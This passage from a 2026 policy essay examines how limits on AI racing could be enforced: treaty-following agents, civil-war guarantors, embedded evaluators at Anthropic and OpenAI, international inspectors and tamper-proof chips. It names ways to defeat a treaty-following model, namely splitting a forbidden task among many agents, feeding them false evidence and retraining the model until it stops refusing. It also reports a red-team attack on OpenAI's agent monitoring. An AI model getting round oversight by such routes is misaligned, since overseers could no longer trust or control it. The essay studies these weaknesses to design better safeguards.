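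*Mind The Gap* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2026) applies the idea to international agreements. It describes "treaty-following AI", an agent that follows instructions loyally unless they would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent reasons about whether the treaty allows the action. Suppose two states have agreed that for 60 days a new model may not help design its successor. If a developer gives the model that task on day 20, the model checks the task against the treaty and refuses.

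Such refusals could partly replace human whistleblowers, who will become rarer as AI takes over research. A developer with few employees will still need its AI agents to cooperate.

The agents would first have to understand the rules. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested AI on the Bluebook, the intricate American manual of legal citation, and concluded from the poor results that AI was a long way from obeying more contested laws. Models have improved greatly since then, so this is weak evidence of what they can do now. Better models would not remove the ambiguity in the rules, however. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats consistent interpretation of legal texts as an open research problem. American and Chinese agents might read the same clause differently, each in its own developer's favour.

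Laws written for people may also fit AI badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, and that an action that is harmless when a person does it can be harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A developer could divide the design of a forbidden successor among a thousand agents, so that none had enough information to recognise a breach. If the treaty releases one side when the other cheats, the developer could also show its agents false evidence that the rival had cheated.

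Occasional mistakes would defeat the safeguard. If an agent refuses 95 per cent of forbidden requests, and each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of sixty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. Refusals would help more if outsiders could see them, because fifty rejected requests to design a successor would be a clear warning.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could agree on rules of behaviour for each other's models, including a ban on military first strikes. Inspectors could re-run part of a model's training to check that the developer had included the rules. Testing the finished model is less reliable, because current tests can't establish what a model will tend to do, especially if its owner wants to deceive the testers. Scher and Thiergart still think such rules could take little enough effort to be worth trying.

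Retraining could undo all of this. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model, or a copy that inspectors never see, until it stops refusing. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the original model had the rule and that the developer was running only that model. They can't yet confirm the second reliably.

A treaty-following model also does not change its owner's preferences. A government that installs one may still want to win the race, but it has made cheating slower and harder. The model therefore works like the foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest considered. The government must already want the agreement enough to install the model.

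### How fast, how lasting and how visible?

New values may spread too slowly to affect the present race. Common security influenced Soviet policy less than four years after the Palme commission published its report in 1982, but the idea took about ten years to win broad agreement in West Germany and never did in the United States. Amodei fears a disaster within six to twelve months. But beliefs can change within that time, especially after a serious accident. A government can also change a company's payoffs in an afternoon, as Anthropic learned when it had to withdraw Fable 5.

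The same history suggests that quick changes can be fragile. Contacts between Western and Soviet experts had almost no effect on policy until Gorbachev came to power, because so much depended on one leader. A later leader could have reversed his policy just as quickly, and China's centralised system carries the same risk. West Germany's slower process won over both main parties, so the policy depended less on who was in office.

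The nuclear taboo lasted through presidents who didn't share it. Enough other people thought nuclear weapons were wrong that using them would have hurt Nixon politically. When many voters, officials and allies hold a value, even leaders who don't hold it have an incentive to act on it. Public concern about AI will restrain a future president only if voters are willing to punish a breach of limits on it, and the 2026 polls don't show that they are.

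A rival may also fail to recognise a real change. The West German government welcomed Gorbachev's new policy from about mid-1986, but the incoming American administration was still cautious in early 1989. Both had seen the same speeches and concessions. Outsiders can confirm a change in the law much more easily than a change in preferences, although they must still find out whether anyone enforces the law.

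Between developers, changing payoffs is the most practical approach, because a law can penalise every company at once. Employees' values may help too, since a company that needs scarce researchers will find it harder to pursue a project they refuse to work on. A government can change a developer's payoffs directly, while a developer influences the government mainly through evidence and lobbying. For rival states, the best prospect is to change beliefs with evidence that both can check. If Chinese researchers could reproduce an American test in which a model escaped control, the Chinese government would not have to rely on American claims about the danger.

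### Persuasion and manipulation

Trying to change what someone believes or values raises an ethical question, particularly when the person advising restraint would benefit from that restraint. Persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by hiding who is speaking or inventing evidence. A useful test is whether the attempt would still work if its targets knew what the other side was doing and why.

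The Palme commission passes this test. Arbatov knew whom he was working with, and anyone could read the report. An American agency that secretly paid Chinese writers to exaggerate the dangers of AI would fail it, even if it sincerely wanted to prevent a catastrophe. If the payments were discovered, Beijing would also doubt genuine warnings. A developer would fail the test too if it quietly trained a popular chatbot to steer users towards the company's preferred AI policy, because users would not know that the company was lobbying them.

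## Could a third party guarantee the limits?

Two parties that distrust each other and want different things can still keep an agreement if a third party will punish whichever of them breaks it. This is why Fearon's two gunslingers needed a sheriff. The best evidence on whether outsiders can fill that role comes from civil wars, where one side's broken promise can get the other side killed.

### Guarantors in civil wars

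Barbara Walter, a political scientist, studied 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990 in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). Only 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. The two sides held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 wars, so unwillingness to talk was not the main obstacle. The talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the sides had been fighting about, and usually failed when none did.

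Walter defined a guarantee as any explicit or implied promise by an outside power to protect the two sides while they carried out the treaty. Such a treaty typically requires rebels to hand in their weapons, leave the territory they hold and rely on an army that was recently trying to kill them. They then cannot defend themselves or punish a broken promise. The same kind of power shift ruined the deal in Powell's example. A guarantor protects the disarmed side until it has a secure place in the new government and army.

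In *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter extended the study to 72 civil wars that began between 1940 and 1992. Treaties were much more likely to succeed if an outsider guaranteed the parties' safety and the terms gave each side a share of power. She looked closely at one success, Zimbabwe, and one failure, Rwanda. In Zimbabwe, a British governor took charge in December 1979, a Commonwealth force of more than a thousand soldiers watched over the guerrillas at their assembly points until the election, and the settlement held. Rwanda's 1993 treaty brought a larger UN force of about 2,500. But after extremists killed ten Belgian peacekeepers in April 1994, Belgium withdrew its troops, and the Security Council cut the force to 270 during the genocide.

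Seventeen sets of talks are a small sample, and guarantors choose which wars to get involved in. Suppose easy settlements hold 80 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent. If outsiders guarantee only the easy ones, guaranteed settlements will hold four times as often as the rest, even if the guarantors have no effect. Virginia Page Fortna controlled for the difficulty of each case in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004) and still found that peace lasted longer where peacekeepers were present. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, compared UN missions with similar conflicts that had none. Missions that arrived after the fighting had stopped made peace last longer, but missions sent into a continuing war had no clear effect. Outsiders therefore seem better at preserving a settlement than at forcing one.

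Limits between AI rivals would be harder to guarantee than a peace between the parties to a civil war, for two reasons. A guarantor in a civil war is usually much stronger than either side, but no third party is much stronger than the United States or China. The danger in a civil war also lessens once the sides have merged their armies, whereas AI developers would remain rivals, so their guarantor would have to stay indefinitely.

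### What a guarantor needs

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a party got 4 by deploying alone and 3 by keeping the limit. A guarantor must therefore reduce the payoff from cheating by at least 1 on average. Suppose it detects a breach with probability d, acts on what it finds with probability w, and imposes a penalty of F. The limit then holds if

d × w × F ≥ 1

A guarantor that detects 80 per cent of breaches and acts on half of them needs a penalty of at least 2.5 times the gain from a breach to deter it. If the detection rate, the chance of acting or the penalty is zero, the guarantee deters nothing. A guarantor therefore needs access to information, a reason to act and the power to punish. In Rwanda, the guarantor lost its reason to act once its own soldiers were dying.

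Both sides must also accept the guarantor, which could penalise a party that kept the limit. If b is the chance of that, the condition becomes (d − b) × w × F ≥ 1. With b at 10 per cent, a penalty of about 2.9 is enough, and an honest party's expected payoff is still about 2.9. With b at 60 per cent, the penalty has to be 10, and the expected payoff falls to 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 0. An honest party would get 1 from a race, so it would reject the guarantor.

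No candidate meets all four requirements:

| Candidate | Access to information | Power to punish | Reason to act | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, between American developers | It can demand access | Strong | Mixed, since it also buys AI | Reluctant |
| Embedded evaluators | Deep at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Publicity only | Strong, if they don't depend on the company | Companies accept them; some officials object |
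| International inspectorate | Whatever its hosts allow | None over the strongest states | Depends on its members | Possible, with limited powers |
| Middle powers | Little | Some, through chip supplies | Strong | Weak |
| Rule-enforcing chips | Detailed but private | They can refuse to run | They act automatically | Depends on who makes them |

### A government that buys what it polices

The US government is the obvious guarantor between two American developers. It can demand evidence from both and, as the Fable 5 order showed, quickly take a product off the market. But it is also a customer and a rival for control of the technology. The Pentagon had already penalised Anthropic for refusing certain military uses. An agency that relies on a model may not want to withdraw it, and one developer may fear that officials will overlook the other's breach in return for access they could not otherwise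 get.

President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", a task force he announced on 4 October 2026, combines these roles. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that its leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads it. Intelligence agencies and the military have an interest in getting the strongest models early. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by around the start of February. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the first announcements that gave it a role in enforcing companies' promises.

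A government could become a better guarantor by separating the officials who buy AI from those who judge breaches, and by letting companies appeal to a court. Neither change would help an American developer that fears a Chinese one, because the US government can punish only the American one.

### Four layers and no penalty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, leaves enforcement largely to the companies. As Mascellino reports, each company should set up four layers of control:

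1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

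Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump described the pact as "morally binding". David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The pact contains no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

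CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to audit against.

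A company that missed these dates would suffer embarrassment and perhaps some pressure from officials. It could meet them all without having to delay a model. But the accord does create an opening for outside scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it appointed its assessors in November.

### Outsiders inside the company

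A government wants to know what a developer is doing, and the developer fears that officials will leak or misuse what they learn. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's, can act as an intermediary. Amodei called such evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace.

On 15 October Anthropic admitted six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, on more restrictive terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes in detail.

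| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Open-ended | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce's first study |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Main gaps in access | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Internal chat; anything OpenAI withholds from Apollo on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds |
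| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because they are unfavourable |

If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cut was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains. That makes it harder to hide a bad result by calling it a trade secret. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

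OpenAI's terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. None of the four studies covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is a larger problem for a limit on deployment because the assessors could do excellent work without noticing that the company had skipped a stage.

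Outsiders with good access have already contradicted a company in public. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR had studied about eleven weeks of internal data, in a project separate from the embedded team. But Anthropic cut details, which limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic had sped up, but could not check by how much.

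Outside scrutiny can also lead a company to change its practices. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

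Small teams can examine only a little of what a large company does. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers saying that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers also admitted this in their own report.

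### Who pays, appoints and dismisses the evaluator?

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks but, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can penalise the bank, and the bank can't remove the examiner. Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily, and no federal law requires either Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators.

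METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR announced in August that it had raised $71 million in donations in six months. It does rely on companies for free access to models and computing credits. Several of its staff used to work for AI companies, and Sacks has questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Even if his suspicion is unfair, it matters because a clean report won't reassure a government that distrusts the evaluator.

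OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams in many cases. It reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of the assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

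How auditors are appointed and paid can strongly affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors working under these rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

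AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund for evaluators, with a public body assigning them for fixed terms and holding the sole power to dismiss them. Evaluating an AI company takes rarer skills than measuring smoke, so there might be very few qualified people to choose from at random. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legally requiring companies to have embedded evaluators, which would at least stop a company from removing them all after a bad report. If the law also required evaluators to report breaches to a regulator with the power to block a launch, the regulator could punish breaches that the evaluators found through their access to the company's information.

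### An inspectorate without an army

Proposals for an international AI inspectorate often start from the IAEA, whose inspectors monitored the Iran deal. States declare their nuclear material, and the inspectors check the declarations. If the amounts don't match and the state can't explain why, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency can't punish a state by itself, and both the United States and China can veto action by the Council.

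The IAEA has also never had to verify that the leading powers are keeping to limits, as an AI inspectorate would. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States, China and three other states to have nuclear weapons, and these five let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose. The inspectors mainly watch countries that have promised not to build a bomb. An AI agreement would be pointless if it exempted the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI.

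North Korea's case shows the value and the limits of inspectors. In 1992 they found that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, and in 1993 the IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. The freeze lasted until 2002, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. Governments can also ignore inspectors' findings. In March 2003 the IAEA's director told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded later that month.

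An AI inspectorate could not force the United States or China to withdraw a model. Both have nuclear weapons, and economic sanctions against either would badly hurt the countries that imposed them. But each rival can punish the other by lifting its own limits, and an inspectorate can help by providing the reliable information they lack about when to do so. Each is more likely to believe a neutral inspector than the other's spies.

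In the assurance game, an inspection report may be enough to change a party's choice. Suppose A thinks the chance that B will keep the limit is one third, and A will keep it only if that chance is at least one half. Inspectors give a clean report to 95 per cent of parties that keep the limit and to 30 per cent of those that cheat. After a clean report on B, A's estimate should rise to (0.95 × 1/3) / (0.95 × 1/3 + 0.30 × 2/3), or about 61 per cent, so A will keep the limit. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same report helps only if a party that cheats still has reason to fear the other side's response.

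### Middle powers and the Manchester Compact

A group of middle powers would have more leverage than an inspectorate. The Dutch company ASML dominates the supply of machines for making the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes with them. Together they could slow a country's AI programme by withholding supplies, although its existing data centres would keep running. These countries would also have good reason to act, since an AI catastrophe in either leading country would harm them too.

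Using that leverage would be hard. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all rely on the United States for their defence, so Washington could press any of them to stop cooperating with the others. China would expect such a group to be much stricter with Beijing than with Washington, particularly since China already faces restrictions on chips and the machines that make them. This expectation of unequal treatment is the problem that a high b creates for a guarantor.

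Britain has proposed a less ambitious agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

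The G20 gives the compact its best chance of acceptance because both leading powers and many middle powers already belong to it. But it works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts, so either leading power could weaken the text or ignore it later. Beijing may also doubt that Britain, a close American ally, would be neutral. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. That leaves Britain asking other countries to accept independent checks that it has not yet made compulsory at home.

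Disclosure could be the most useful part of the compact. If members agreed on what counts as an incident and how soon to report it, a company in one country would find it harder to keep quiet about a failure that a company in another would have to announce. This rule requires someone to notice missing reports, but it doesn't require a guarantor with military power.

### Chips that check and enforce the rules

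If no government or agency is acceptable to both sides, the chips themselves might do part of the work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a security system to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure together with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor.
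2. Whoever has authority over the rules loads them into the processor. This could be the chip's owner or a specified number of states acting together.
3. The processor observes the work and exchanges authenticated messages with the processors on other chips. Together they can certify a statement such as "this model took less than the agreed amount of computing to train", without revealing the exact amount or how the model works.
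4. If the rules forbid a task, the processor can block it. Otherwise it only certifies what happened.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by burning out thousands of tiny fuses.
6. The processor needs a software update at regular intervals, for example every three months. Without one, the AI chip stops working.

Suppose two states agree that a new model may run only for twenty vetted partners during its first 60 days. The developer's chips could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can run them. On day 61, if the tests have gone well, both states sign an update that allows the next stage. If a serious fault appears, they sign one that returns the model to the earlier stage. The probability w that the guarantor acts is close to one, because the chips block a prohibited task automatically and nobody has to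 decide whether to start a crisis over a breach.

The same devices could reduce the power shift that makes a laggard contest its rival's lead. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could place its model on sealed chips held by another state. The second state could use the model in private, and the first could not cut off its access. The second state also could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. This guaranteed access might be enough to save the deal in Powell's example.

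### Who makes the chips, and who updates them?

With the device, states have to trust engineers instead of inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that states may fear a hidden backdoor even in a design that anyone can read. People have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. China and the United States would have the same worry about security chips from each other's companies.

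Rivals could design the device together and make each side justify every choice. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also make one of two enclosures, one inside the other. A backdoor would then work only if both blocs had agreed to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent, though they give these figures only as an example.

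The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc on site and having someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor. Testers would take apart about one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat altered 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but with 100 the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. That may be good protection against secretly training a large model, which takes many chips, but a single altered device might be enough to steal a model's weights.

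Updates to the chips create a different danger. If both the United States and China must approve each update, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one can update the chips alone, the other has no guarantee that the limits will hold. States could agree that old rules stay in force during a dispute, but then a party that prefers the old rules has no reason to settle. They might also specify a basic set of tasks that no update can forbid, so that a dispute over frontier models doesn't stop a hospital's computers.

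Early parts of the technology already exist. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the two sides first approved the code, and secure hardware confirmed that only this code was running on the encrypted prompts and weights. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence. Both parties were willing, so the test doesn't show that the hardware would survive an attack by a state.

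Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the main components could be ready in the coming years, although early versions might have weaker security and support only simple rules. Older chips would remain in use after production starts. If all new AI chips carried the device and total computing power doubled every year, older chips would still provide half the total after one year and an eighth after three. States would have to register these chips or accept that a violator could use them.

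Such chips may arrive too late for the danger Amodei fears, and the two sides would still need an institution they both accept. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an international body would eventually have to approve the design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips. Governments could start setting up that body before the hardware is ready.
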